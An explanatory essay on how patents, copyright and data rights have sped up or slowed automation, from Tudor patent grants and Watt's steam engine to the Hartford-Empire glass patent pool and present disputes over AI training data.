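# Intellectual property rules and the pace of automation

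## Patents, copyright and data rights, and how each can affect automation

Intellectual property law gives people and firms control over inventions, writings, music and other things that cost a lot to create and little to copy. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Intellectual property law affects automation when a firm needs permission to build a machine or to copy the material a machine learns from, or when it wants to stop rivals from selling what it makes. Rulers and courts have dealt with these questions for more than four centuries, from requests for patents on labour-saving machines in Tudor England to the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 over the books, pictures and songs used to train AI models.

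People disagree about what these disputes achieve. Some think the rules shape investment, so a country with strict rules gets fewer machines or different ones. Others think firms build the machines anyway and the rules mostly determine who gets paid, with the largest share going to firms that already own big archives. The answer may differ from rule to rule, and much depends on what each right lets its holder stop and for how long.

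### What each right covers

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others making, using or selling an invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) stresses that this is only a right to exclude. The owner of a patent on a machine may still be unable to build it if an earlier patent covers one of its parts. Because a patent covers use, it can be enforced against a factory that runs a copied machine as well as the workshop that built it. US protection generally lasts 20 years from filing, provided the owner pays maintenance fees 3½, 7½ and 11½ years after the grant. After that, the patent no longer stops others from building and running the machine. Before then, the owner can sell a licence, which is in essence a promise not to sue.

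Most countries have little room to depart from this pattern. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to grant patents that last at least 20 years from filing. According to a guide from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, it also forbids them to exclude any field of technology, though they may refuse patents on grounds of public order or morality and for certain medical methods, plants and animals. A government that refused patents to labour-saving machines as a class would probably breach the agreement.

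Copyright is the right to control copying of an original work such as a book, song, picture or program. It covers the author's expression but not ideas, facts, processes or methods. *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from the US Ninth Circuit, illustrates this limit with the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Similarly, the author of a bookkeeping manual can stop a software firm from reprinting it, but not from selling a program that keeps accounts by its method. So copyright does not prevent a machine from doing a person's job. It matters when the machine contains or needs copies of protected works, either in the code that runs it or in its training data, meaning the text, images, sound or records from which an AI model learns.

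Copyright also lasts far longer than a patent. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Long Does Copyright Protection Last?* gives the author's life plus 70 years as the general rule for works created since 1978. For works made for hire, which belong to an employer from the start, the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. If a company files for a patent on a machine in 2026 and publishes the control software the same year, the patent would expire in 2046 and the copyright at the end of 2121. A firm that wants to use the technology may be able to wait for the patent to expire, but waiting for the copyright is impractical.

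A copyright exception allows copying without permission for a stated purpose. The United States has an open-ended exception, fair use, which courts decide case by case on four factors. The EU tends to list specific exceptions instead. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, one of the *Measures to adapt exceptions and limitations to the digital and cross-border environment*, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means copying in bulk for analysis by computer. Right holders can opt out of this exception, and for online material the opt-out can be a machine-readable notice. They cannot opt out of a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. AI developers need an exception or a licence if training involves copying, and Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, written for the EU's Court of Justice,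 takes the view that it does. The TRIPS treaty, in the text published by the Japan Patent Office, confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation.

Data rights are a looser category than patents or copyright. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) separate privacy and data-protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, from rights that work like property. Data-protection law lets people object to some uses of records about them, whoever holds the records, and it applies for as long as the records identify a living person. The EU's database right is closer to property. It lets someone who invested substantially in a collection of data stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years, but substantial new investment restarts the term, so a firm that keeps its database up to date can hold the right more or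 less indefinitely.

### Fewer machines, different machines, or the same machines with the money elsewhere

Any of these rights can reduce or delay automation. If the owner refuses a licence, or charges more than the machine would save, people keep doing the work until the price drops or the right expires.

Intellectual property rights can also change the kind of automation that gets built. Google patented the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, in 2019. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI and Anthropic pay Google nothing because the patent covers a design with both an encoder and a decoder, and their models use only a decoder. If that is right, the patent affected how models were designed, not how many were built. Copyright can similarly affect which material a model learns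 from. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, note that works with a clear licence status are very unlikely to be a random sample of everything online. A developer who uses only these works gets a model with different gaps.

The firm may also buy the same machine at the same time as it would have without the right, and pay part of the saving to the right's owner. Economists call this a transfer. It may matter a great deal to the firm and the owner, but it doesn't change the amount of automation.

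### When a firm automates

A simple rule shows which of these to expect. Take a firm with N tasks for a machine to do over the machine's working life. Let w be the labour cost per task, c the machine's running cost per task, r a royalty per task, K the cost of setting up, and F a fixed licence fee. Leaving interest aside, the firm automates if

N(w − c − r) > K + F

The left side is what the machine saves, which grows with the number of tasks, while the right side is the same for large and small firms. Suppose labour costs $10 a task, the machine costs $6 a task, and setup costs $3 million. A small firm has one million tasks and a large firm has ten million. For these made-up numbers, the table shows each firm's gain from automating and what the owner of the right collects.

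| Licence terms | Small firm's gain | Large firm's gain | Owner collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $1m | $37m | nothing |
| Fixed fee of $2m | −$1m, so it keeps its workers | $35m | $2m |
| Royalty of $0.50 a task | $0.5m | $32m | $5.5m |
| Royalty of $1.50 a task | −$0.5m, so it keeps its workers | $22m | $15m |

The $2 million fee stops the small firm from automating, because it would spend $5 million, including the fee, to save $4 million. The large firm pays the same fee, but it is small relative to the firm's savings. With a royalty of $0.50 per unit, both firms automate and pay the owner a total of $5.5 million. At $1.50, the small firm no longer automates. The small firm breaks even at a royalty of $1 and the large firm at $3.70.

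The owner collects more at $1.50 than at $0.50 despite losing a customer. An owner who could see each firm's accounts would charge the small firm a little under $1 a task and lose no customers. An owner who must post one price has no reason to go that low, since the large firm alone will pay almost $37 million. The loss of automation therefore falls on small users, and it results from ordinary pricing, not from an attempt to save jobs.

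In the same example, the royalty can also delay automation or redirect it to a different machine. With the royalty at $1.50, the small firm starts to gain once the machine's running cost falls below $5.50 a task. If engineers cut that cost a little every year, the royalty only delays the purchase. But if a patent-free rival costs the same to set up and $6.70 a task to run, the small firm would gain $0.3 million from the rival and lose $0.5 million on the patented machine, so it buys the rival. The workers lose the tasks either way, and the firm ends up with a worse machine that costs $0.70 a task more to run than the patented one does before the royalty.

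Besides payments to owners, F includes the cost of finding out whom to pay, and none of that money reaches a right holder. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened, distinguishes "bounded" AI models, whose training sources are few and known, from "unbounded" ones. A tool that drafts plots for one television series, trained on that show's old scripts, is bounded because the developer knows who owns the scripts and can strike a deal before copying them. A model that learns from text scraped across the web is unbounded, and the cost of negotiating may be very high. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites a 2010 estimate that clearing the rights in old works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them. Unclear law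 also adds legal fees to F. Cooper and colleagues argue that legal uncertainty therefore favours developers with large legal teams, as the rule would predict for any fixed cost.

The rule takes the price of human work as given, but a payment rule can change that price. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells pictures or similar content by two creators, one better than the other, alongside output from an AI that the platform trained on both creators' work. The platform sets all the prices. If it pays nothing for training data, a creator who stops selling will leave and take her data with her, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough for the weaker creator to go on selling. If it must share AI revenue with creators, that share is enough to keep her on the platform even if she sells nothing.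 The platform then raises the price of human work, and buyers move to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before. The weaker creator sells nothing and earns only her share of AI revenue.

Both creators are better off in this model, and consumers are worse off. The result is theoretical, and it depends on one firm controlling both prices and on a creator being able to withdraw her data by leaving. A developer who scraped the web need not worry about such withdrawals. The result also weakens if the AI takes enough effort to prompt. Still, it is a counterexample to the common assumption that making AI firms pay must slow the replacement of people.

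### Rewarding the inventor and taxing the user

Patents are partly meant to encourage people to invent machines in the first place. Lutes describes the problem for creative works, and it also applies to machines. The creator bears a high fixed cost, copiers bear almost none, and competition from copiers drives the price down to the cost of making one more copy. The creator never recovers the fixed cost and so may not start the work.

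Suppose the machine in the example cost $20 million to develop, and twelve firms with ten million tasks each want it. If rivals can copy it freely, the inventor earns little and perhaps never builds it, and nobody automates. If a patent lets the inventor charge each firm $2 million, the fees bring in $24 million, so the inventor builds the machine. But until the patent expires, the fee raises the number of tasks a firm needs for the machine to be worth buying from 750,000 to 1.25 million. A $3 million fee would bring in $36 million and raise that cut-off to 1.5 million tasks, with no added benefit to the world, because the inventor would have built the machine for the lower fee.

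That last step leaves out the risk that the invention will not work. An inventor who gives the project an even chance of failing needs to expect $40 million from success, which requires a fee of about $3.3 million from each of the twelve. A stronger right can therefore encourage riskier inventions while slowing the spread of each one, and nobody can calculate the best strength without knowing what inventors would have done otherwise. Earlier patents complicate the calculation further, since the next inventor may have to pay for a licence before improving the machine.

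Copyright in training data works differently, because it pays the creators of the works used for training rather than the inventor of the machine. The argument that it speeds up AI depends on the supply of new works. Peukert points out that paying for existing works adds no data, while the prospect of payment for future works may keep people creating them. In his model, the royalty also acts as a tax on AI firms' sales, and users bear some of it through higher prices. With competition set at the midpoint of his scale, a 10% royalty raises the price of AI by about 5% and cuts its use by about 5%. Once the royalty pays for enough new work to keep the data fresh, raising it further only increases prices, transfers and administrative costs.

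Goldstein and Salib doubt that copyright is needed even to sustain the flow of new human work. They argue that readers will keep buying poems by people while AI writes poor poetry, and that once it writes good poetry, the public has no reason to protect human poets. They concede that the case is harder if AI can imitate any style but cannot invent one, but answer that AI companies could then hire people to write. Much of the disagreement depends on whether future models will need new human work, and whether private contracts would pay for enough of it.

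### What counts as deliberate

A rule's effect on the pace of automation is deliberate if someone made, kept or invoked the rule to slow automation down or speed it up. Margoni and Kretschmer trace how the EU arrived at its text and data mining exceptions by using copyright law to enable new technologies, an example of a deliberate effort to speed automation up.

The best evidence of why a decision was made is a reason the decision-maker recorded at the time, such as in a preamble, an official's answer to an applicant, a judge's written grounds or a memo inside a firm. Campaigners' aims are weaker evidence. Job protection has become a core argument in the AI copyright debate, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI training, the licensing mirage and effective alternatives*, but a court can rule for the campaigners on quite different grounds.

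US copyright law requires a human author. This may well help writers and illustrators, because a studio that replaces them with AI risks having no copyright in the result. But Tang (2025) shows in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* that courts gave other reasons for the rule, namely the wording of older statutes and the idea that machines need no incentive to create. Tang finds those reasons weak and proposes a better one, the protection of creative workers. On the present record, any slowing of automation is a side effect, but it would become deliberate if Congress re-enacted the same rule for Tang's reason. Goldstein and Salib object to using copyright this way. They would rather support displaced workers through general taxation, because making AI labs bear the cost slows AI for everyone, though they allow that a slower pace might also be safer.

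Right holders seldom publish their motives, so their prices have to serve as evidence, though prices are easy to misread. The owner who charged $1.50 shut out the small firm while trying to make money. An owner who refuses every offer seems more likely to be trying to block the machine's use, but may instead want to run it without competition, in which case the tasks are still automated. The intent to block is clearer when an owner turns down a price above anything it could earn from the invention and leaves the machine unused.

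## Refusing patents to labour-saving machines in early modern England

English patents began as favours that the monarch granted by open letter, or letters patent. In the sixteenth century, a patent could give its holder a monopoly on a new manufacture, permission to ignore a statute, or the right to fine people who broke one. The Crown could attach conditions, and employment was one of its concerns.

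### How royal grants worked

William Cecil, later Lord Burghley, was Elizabeth I's chief minister and used patents to bring in industries that England lacked. According to MacLeod and Nuvolari's *Patents and Industrialisation*, the patent holder had to start work promptly, sell more cheaply than importers and fully train English apprentices. The government also consulted the guilds, which ran the established trades, to avoid harming them.

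Hulme's *The History of the Patent System under the Prerogative* lists the industrial monopolies that Elizabeth granted between 1561 and 1570. The first went to two makers of hard white soap, who had to employ at least two native-born servants. A 1565 grant for Spanish leather required one English apprentice for every foreigner employed, and a 1567 grant for window glass was valid only if the French holders taught their craft to the English. Dent's *Generally Inconvenient* (2009) connects such conditions to the enclosure of land by individual owners earlier in the century, which had left many people wandering in search of work.

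These industries mostly competed with imports, so they created English jobs without threatening many others. An invention that competed with an English trade had a weaker claim to a patent. In 1571 Richard Matthew obtained a patent for knife handles made of horn and metal plate. The Cutlers' Company did not dispute that the handles were valuable, but told the Privy Council that the monopoly would ruin its members, their families and their apprentices. In Hulme's account, the patent failed because the system existed to introduce new industries, not to displace old ones. But Matthew's invention was a product, not a labour-saving machine, and the cutlers wanted to be free to make it themselves, so the patent's defeat probably increased production of the new handles.

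Elizabeth did grant patents for some machines, including a dredging machine in 1562 and, later, mine-draining engines and grinding machinery. The dredging grant left people free to clear channels by the old method, and the Queen hoped it would encourage others to devise "like good engines". Some of these machines may have created more work than they replaced. The holder of one drainage patent said that mines in Devon and elsewhere were flooded and empty, so pumping them out would have given miners work.

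### The Statute of Monopolies and Coke's fulling mill

Elizabeth and her successor, James I, also gave monopolies to courtiers who had invented nothing. Members of Parliament complained in 1601, and in 1624 Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies, which older sources date to 1623. It made monopolies void, with some exceptions. The most important, in section 6, allowed patents of up to fourteen years for the first inventor of a new manufacture. Such a patent could not be "mischievous to the state by raising prices of commodities at home", harm trade or be "generally inconvenient".

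The section does not mention labour. Dent regards the statute as a political deal between the Crown, the Lords and various interests in the Commons, and suggests that its tests may be only "phrases of compromise". Edward Coke, a lawyer and MP who had helped to promote the bill, later gave "generally inconvenient" a more definite meaning. His *Third Institute*, published in 1644, ten years after his death, illustrates the phrase with a mill for fulling, or thickening, woollen caps and bonnets. The mill could do more in a day than eighty men, and the authorities had ordered the work to be done by human strength because they thought it inconvenient to make so many labourers idle. On this reading, a court could strike down a patent because the machine would put people out of work.

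Coke's commentary is the best evidence that English patent law was ever meant to protect jobs from machines, but it is limited evidence. Coke's precedent was a ban on using a mill, and he extended its reasoning to patents. His commentary was influential, but it was one lawyer's opinion, not a ruling on a patent. Hulme finds no important reported patent decision for more than a century before the late 1700s, so there is little sign that judges applied Coke's test.

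The officials who handled applications don't seem to have applied it either. After 1660 the Attorney General or Solicitor General checked that each patent would not violate the statute or reduce royal revenue. MacLeod and Nuvolari report that these officials refused very few applications, and find no evidence that the government still used patents to steer industry, as Burghley had. One of the rare refusals they know of, from 1774, was for a lotion that supposedly prevented venereal disease.

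Failure may have been more common than that suggests. Billington and Lane (2026) used Home Office records to collect 722 unsuccessful English applications from 1783 to 1834, and they link an application's outcome to how novel the invention was and whether the applicant was a technological outsider. But an unsuccessful application was not necessarily refused. Some applicants may have given up because of the price, as a patent for England and Wales cost about £100 when a skilled worker earned £1 to £2 a week.

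### William Lee and the stocking frame

The best-known refusal may never have happened. In the usual story, a clergyman named William Lee invented a knitting machine, the stocking frame, in 1589 and showed it to Elizabeth I, who refused him a patent because it would make beggars of her subjects who lived by hand knitting. The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2019 and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012) both tell this story. The economics blog Conversable Economist traced the words attributed to the Queen to a book that Gravenor Henson published in 1831, more than two centuries after her death. Henson was a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate industry to protect workers' living standards.

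Harte, in *William Lee's Knitting Invention*, found six references to Lee in records from his lifetime. The earliest is a partnership agreement of 1600, in which George Brooke, a baron's son, agreed to invest about £500 in the "secret of the said invention" and share the profits for 22 years. In 1603 Brooke was arrested for treason and executed. In 1605 Lee asked the City of London for the right to trade there and for rooms to work in, apparently without success. In 1609 the Weavers' Company admitted him for £2, on condition that he pay another £1 whenever he set up a loom. By 1612 he was in Rouen, under contract to supply machines and teach French apprentices to use them, and he was still there in 1615.

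The sixth source is the chronicler Edmund Howes, who mentioned Lee in several editions of his work. In 1618 he wrote that Lee had gone to France "because he was not regarded in England". This is the closest any source from Lee's lifetime or soon after comes to the story of a refused patent, but it describes neglect rather than refusal. None of the six sources mentions Elizabeth or an application for an English patent.

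The Queen first appears in the story in Robert Thoroton's 1677 history of Nottinghamshire, where Lee or his brother demonstrates the machine to her and there is no refusal. Henson's fuller version came from old men who had begun their apprenticeships in the early 1700s, about 120 years after the supposed meeting. It also has Lee dying in France in 1610, two years before he signed the Rouen contract. The modern historian Anton Howes rejects the story because there is no evidence that Elizabeth held the frame back. Harte is more cautious and includes the Queen's disapproval among the possible reasons Lee left, along with hostility from London trades and his lack of business experience.

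Henson's version is a poor example of job protection. His Elizabeth worries about the knitters, but she also says that a monopoly on supplying stockings to all her subjects is too much to give one person. She might have granted a patent for silk stockings, which few people wore. So even if she said something like this, she was objecting partly to the monopoly.

The frame spread without a patent, although slowly at first. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) reports that Lee's original machine probably knitted only 8 stitches to the inch, while surviving hand-knitted stockings from the period have 15 to 25. Later improvements raised the machine to about 20. By 1657 a frame had more than 2,000 parts, which must have made it expensive. Harte points out that women in the Midlands knitted cheaply as a sideline, whereas wages in London were rising. Under the simple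 adoption rule given earlier, the setup cost was high and the saving on each stocking was low, at least outside London.

England soon regained the machine after Lee moved to France. The framework knitters told Oliver Cromwell in a 1657 petition that seven of the nine workmen Lee took to Rouen had come back with their frames. Cromwell gave the knitters a charter that year, and Charles II extended their company's reach to all of England and Wales in 1663. England had 700 frames in 1669, employing 1,200 people, three-fifths of whom made silk stockings. By 1714 it had 8,000 or 9,000 frames, growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year.

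The seventeenth-century writer John Aubrey recorded that Cromwell's government had made it a felony to export the knitting frame. If Aubrey was right, the government was by then trying to keep the machine in the country, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to protect hand knitters from it.

It's unclear whether a patent would have sped any of this up. It might have attracted another backer after Brooke's execution and kept Lee in England. But even a 21-year patent issued in 1589, the same length as several of Elizabeth's grants, would have run out in 1610, decades before the industry grew large.

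### When inventors began to say that they saved labour

If officials disliked labour-saving machines, inventors had a reason to describe them differently. MacLeod's chapter *The goals of invention* (1988) studies the reasons English patentees gave for their inventions between 1660 and 1800. She asks whether they cared more about saving labour or capital, and whether they worried about the cost to local taxpayers of supporting the unemployed through the parish rates.

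MacLeod's *Inventing the Industrial Revolution* questions the idea that inventors chiefly aimed to save labour. Only a small minority of patentees gave this as their purpose. Far more said they would save capital or improve a product's quality, and in the earlier decades some promised to create work for the poor. Open claims to save labour seem to have become respectable only in the later eighteenth century.

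The small number of patentees who claimed to save labour is weak evidence of what their machines did. An inventor who boasted of replacing fifty workers was also telling local taxpayers that they might have to support fifty families. He could instead say, often truthfully, that the same machine made better cloth or wasted less material. MacLeod also warns that the patent rolls are a poor guide to the direction of technical change, since many inventions never entered them. Her evidence does show which purposes patentees thought it wise to announce.

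### What did stop machines

If a patent was refused, anyone could still build the machine without paying a royalty, so a government that wanted to keep it out of workshops had to forbid its use.

Tudor governments banned the gig-mill, which raised the nap on cloth and did the work of many workers, but they had few ways to enforce the ban. Dent explains that the Crown had no paid inspectors, so it gave private individuals the right to enforce particular statutes, including the one against gig-mills. Holders of these grants could levy fines on offenders. The gig-mill grant would have been of little use unless some clothiers were using the machines despite the ban.

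The Statute of Monopolies made this kind of enforcement harder. Its first section voided any grant of a statute's penalties made before a court had given judgment, and private enforcers expected to earn their living from such grants. The law that Coke read as protecting labourers from machines therefore also weakened one of the few means of keeping machines out.

Section 9 of the Statute of Monopolies preserved the charters of towns and trade companies, so these could still decide who worked in a trade and on what terms. The Weavers' Company had used this power to charge William Lee £1 a loom, which would have slowed him down without stopping him. By the 1660s the framework knitters had a company of their own, and the guild system supported the use of the machine.

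By the late eighteenth century, the Crown was granting patents for steam engines and spinning machines, and workers who wanted to stop a machine sought a ban rather than the refusal of a patent. In the 1790s, new combing machines threatened the hand wool-combers' trade, which employed nearly 50,000 men. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, describes a bill in the House of Commons to suppress the machine. More than forty petitions supported the bill, but Parliament rejected it. Cancelling a patent on the machine would not have helped the combers, because every mill owner could then have copied it for free.

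## Patents on steam engines, spinning machines and glass-making machines

If a patent limits the use of a machine, more people should use the machine once the patent ends. Historians have looked for this pattern in steam power after James Watt's patent expired in 1800, and in cotton spinning after Richard Arkwright lost his patents in 1785. The evidence of what patent owners wanted is better for American glass-making, because a government antitrust suit filed in 1939 brought thousands of company letters and memos into court.

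### Watt's steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine had pumped water out of British mines since 1712. Steam filled its cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston into the vacuum. The water also cooled the cylinder, so each stroke wasted coal reheating it. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot. He obtained a patent in January 1769 that would normally have expired after fourteen years, in 1783. In 1775 he and his business partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, persuaded Parliament to extend it to 1800.

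Watt's separate condenser saved coal rather than labour. Newcomen's design was free to all by then, so a mine owner could replace horses with steam without Watt's permission, and needed it only to do the job with less fuel. Boulton and Watt typically charged a mine a third of the value of the coal their engine saved. Under the adoption rule given earlier, this royalty means that a machine must do one and a half times as much work to repay its set-up cost. The charge would have mattered most where engines had little work to do or coal was cheap.

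Boldrin and Levine (2008), economists who oppose patents, make the best-known case against Watt's patents in *James Watt*. They calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt held his patents and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. Fuel efficiency changed little while the patents were in force, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

Boldrin and Levine argue that anyone with a better engine still needed the patented separate condenser. Jonathan Hornblower patented an engine with two cylinders in 1781. Boulton and Watt claimed that it infringed their patent, and after a court decision in 1799 Hornblower had to pay them a large sum in past royalties. Arthur Woolf revived the two-cylinder principle in 1804. William Murdoch, who worked for Boulton and Watt, developed a high-pressure engine in the early 1780s. Boldrin and Levine say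 that his employers used their patent to stop him, and estimate that it held back high-pressure steam by about 16 years.

James Pickard's patent also hindered Watt. It covered the use of a crank to turn an engine's up-and-down stroke into the rotation that factories needed. Watt used a less efficient set of gears instead and adopted the crank only in 1794, when the patent expired.

The horsepower figures are weaker evidence than they look. In their notes, Boldrin and Levine put British steam power at about 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 100,000 in 1815. They got the 1815 figure by averaging estimates for 1800 and 1830, which implies about 165,000 horsepower in 1830. The 750 a year is an average over the forty years to 1800, and Watt had no patent for the first nine of them. On these numbers, steam power grew by about 5.0 percent a year before 1800 and 5.3 percent a year afterwards.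 If the earlier rate had continued, Britain would have added about 3,900 horsepower a year between 1800 and 1830. Growth might still have been faster without the patent, but the figures show no sudden acceleration when it ended.

In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, Selgin and Turner (2006) attacked an earlier version of the argument, a 2003 lecture in which Boldrin and Levine said that the patent had delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. Selgin and Turner called the lecture's summary of the history distorted. In the 2008 text, Boldrin and Levine only ask whether Watt's use of the law set the Industrial Revolution back by a decade or two, though they still say that the patent probably delayed the mass adoption of steam engines.

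There is also disagreement about whether Watt's patent delayed high-pressure engines, which push the piston with strong steam and can do without a condenser. These engines arrived only after 1800, but Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt’s Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They think the patent may even have sped up the arrival of high-pressure steam, because it gave the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to revive a supposedly obsolete design that avoided Watt's rights.

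The dispute over Watt's patent depends largely on what it covered. In *Intellectual Steam*, the economist Langlois (2010) reports Selgin and Turner's view that English law did not allow a patent on a general idea, so Watt owned only a particular device, the condenser. Boldrin and Levine reply that Boulton and Watt had added the high-pressure engine to their patent without spending anything on developing it. Langlois finds Selgin and Turner persuasive and adds that metalworking was not yet good enough for strong boilers. The patent and the weak boilers could both have discouraged work on high-pressure engines, since an engineer who already feared that a boiler would burst had even less reason to risk a lawsuit.

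Langlois also cites a calculation by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine. If so, a shortage of Watt engines can't have held the whole economy back much before 1800. The calculation is less useful for judging high-pressure steam, since most of the benefit from those engines came later.

Scholars also disagree about licensing. Boldrin and Levine quote the economist Frederic Scherer, who concluded that Boulton and Watt slowed improvements by refusing to license the condenser to other engine makers. Bottomley (2021) uses new archival material in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* to argue that the partners were reluctant to sue and were ultimately willing to license other users. Both findings may be right, since a mine owner could pay to run a Watt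 engine even if a rival builder found it hard to get permission to improve on one.

The extension to 1800 is harder to defend than the original patent. Boldrin and Levine point out that Watt had already made the invention when Parliament granted it, and they estimate that the firm had broken even by 1783. But almost no engines were produced before 1775, and Boulton was putting money into an engine that still needed development. Bottomley considers the condenser patent an almost ideal example of a patent that encouraged someone to develop and sell a new technology. A shorter extension might have been enough, but nobody in 1775 knew when the engine would become profitable.

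### Cornish engineers after 1800

The rise in fuel efficiency that Boldrin and Levine describe began about ten years after Watt's patent ended, and much of it took place in Cornish mines. Nuvolari's *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* helps explain the delay. The mines had to pump out deep water and had no coal of their own, so they were among Boulton and Watt's main customers. When the royalties stopped, mine owners were content with the savings and neglected their engines.

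In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing monthly reports on engines' design and performance, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. The main measure was an engine's "duty", the amount of water it lifted with a given quantity of coal. Engineers could see which engines did best and copy their features. Trevithick and Woolf brought high-pressure engines to the Cornish mines in the same decade. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari connects the *Reporter* with the development of engines that used high-pressure steam expansively, letting it do more work before it left the cylinder.

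Nuvolari calls this sharing among Cornish mines collective invention, a term from the economic historian Robert Allen for competing firms that share technical knowledge. It is good evidence that engineers could make large improvements without patents. The end of Watt's patent was not enough on its own, since the reports began only eleven years later. Conditions in Cornwall also favoured sharing. A mine with a better pump did not take customers from its neighbours, because they all sold ore in a market too large for any of them to affect, and many investors owned shares in several mines. Firms that made machines for sale had much less reason to publish their designs.

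### Arkwright's spinning machines

Arkwright's patents covered machines that clearly replaced labour. In 1769 he patented a spinning frame that drew out cotton with rollers and could run on water power. In 1775 he patented machines for carding, which straightens the fibres, and for other steps before spinning. Together, these machines moved spinning into mills from homes, where women had done it on hand-powered wheels. Arkwright built mills and also sold licences to others.

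In 1781 a court ruled against Arkwright's 1775 patent, which covered carding machines, because he had described the machines too obscurely for others to build them. Mill owners then copied the carding machines at some legal risk. His 1769 patent on the spinning frame expired in 1783, which left them free to copy that too. Arkwright won a new case over the 1775 patent in February 1785, but in June the Court of King's Bench cancelled the patent for good.

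Cotton output grew quickly in the 1780s. According to Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton trade, Britain imported about 5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1781, 11 million in 1784, 18 million in 1785 and 31 million in 1790. Patrick Colquhoun, a Glasgow merchant, counted 143 water-powered spinning mills in 1788, compared with perhaps twenty at the start of the decade.

Cheaper access to the machines after the 1785 judgment must have helped increase cotton imports, but imports had already more than doubled before it, and at least three other things were pushing them up. Britain's war with its American colonies ended in 1783, which made trade easier. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, which he never patented, made finer yarn than Arkwright's frame and could replace it for much of the trade. From the mid-1780s mill owners could also buy Watt's rotary engine, so a mill no longer needed a river.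 A simple comparison of the years before and after 1785 can't separate these causes.

Manufacturers who wanted to use the machines challenged the patent. A crowd of workers who wanted to stop the machines had destroyed one of Arkwright's mills near Chorley, Lancashire, in 1779. The judges considered whether Arkwright had invented the machines and described them properly, not whether the machines put spinners out of work. Free copying hurt those spinners, as it would have hurt the wool-combers.

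### Leased machines in the glass industry

In the United States, bottle-making was still largely hand work in 1900. A worker gathered molten glass on the end of a pipe and blew it into shape, sometimes with the help of a semi-automatic machine. In 1903 Michael Owens produced the first fully automatic bottle machine, which sucked molten glass up into moulds.

The main account of what followed comes from Kloeb (1942), the trial judge in the government's antitrust case *United States v. Hartford-Empire Co*. From about 1904, Owens's company gave selected firms exclusive rights to use the machine for one kind of glassware each, such as fruit jars, milk bottles, or wide-mouthed or narrow-necked containers. Owens later told a competitor that the company's policy was to take a third of the saving in royalties, the same share that Boulton and Watt had charged. Some firms, however, could not get a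 licence at any price.

Many manufacturers without licences for Owens's suction machine faced ruin, so they had a strong reason to look for an alternative. After an unsatisfactory early attempt, inventors developed the gob feeder, which dropped measured lumps of molten glass into moulds on a separate forming machine. Owens's patent therefore helped to bring about a competing machine, as Watt's may have done with Trevithick's engine. The gob feeder was also cheaper than the suction machine for firms that made many different products.

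The Hartford-Empire Company, known as Hartford, was the most important owner of gob feeder patents, though it made no glass for sale. It began to put feeders into factories in 1917, and its leases limited automation. Hartford kept ownership of each machine and leased it, usually for eight or ten years, so a manufacturer that displeased Hartford could lose the machine when the lease ended. Each licence named the articles that the firm could make, so a factory with a feeder for one sort of bottle could not freely switch it to another, even if the machine could make both.

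Many licences also limited quantity. The Knox company could make at most 75,000 gross of milk bottles a year, or 10.8 million bottles. When the Buck company exceeded its limit of 52,000 gross in 1929, a director of Thatcher, a competing firm, asked Hartford by how much, because he wanted a way of "holding it down" if the excess was large. The limits affected production. When Hartford widened the Hemingray company's rights, Hemingray's salesmen offered customers large price cuts and said that the firm would make 600,000 gross of drinks bottles that year, up from 300,000.

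Hartford's system of leases and royalties would not have worked if manufacturers could have bought a similar machine elsewhere. In 1924 Hartford and Owens's company ended their patent disputes and agreed to share Hartford's royalty income above $600,000 a year. Owens's company also got a veto over new licences for feeders that used its inventions. The two companies then set out to buy the other feeder patents. One competitor, William Miller, sold feeders outright for $5,000, and an Owens official asked where that left "the royalty game". The companies bought Miller's patents in 1925 for $145,000, and Hartford sued his existing customers. Nearly all of them eventually gave up ownership of their machines and took Hartford leases. Buying out another rival cost $1.6 million.

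Hazel-Atlas, the second-largest container maker, fought Hartford in court until 1932, when it settled in exchange for a third of Hartford's royalty income above $850,000. Most of the remaining resistance then collapsed. In the next few years Hartford gained control over forming machines and lehrs, the long heated tunnels in which new glass cools slowly. An official of Amsler-Morton, which made lehrs, testified that a vice-president of Owens's company had threatened to sue Amsler-Morton out of business and had said that no glass manufacturer would be "allowed to own one piece of equipment".

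By 1938 the group had pooled more than 800 patents. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), 94 percent of feeder-made glass containers came from machinery licensed under the pool. Hartford-Empire usually refused to license newcomers, though it said it had licensed two. The industry's trade association sent production quotas to its members and tried to talk outsiders out of building factories.

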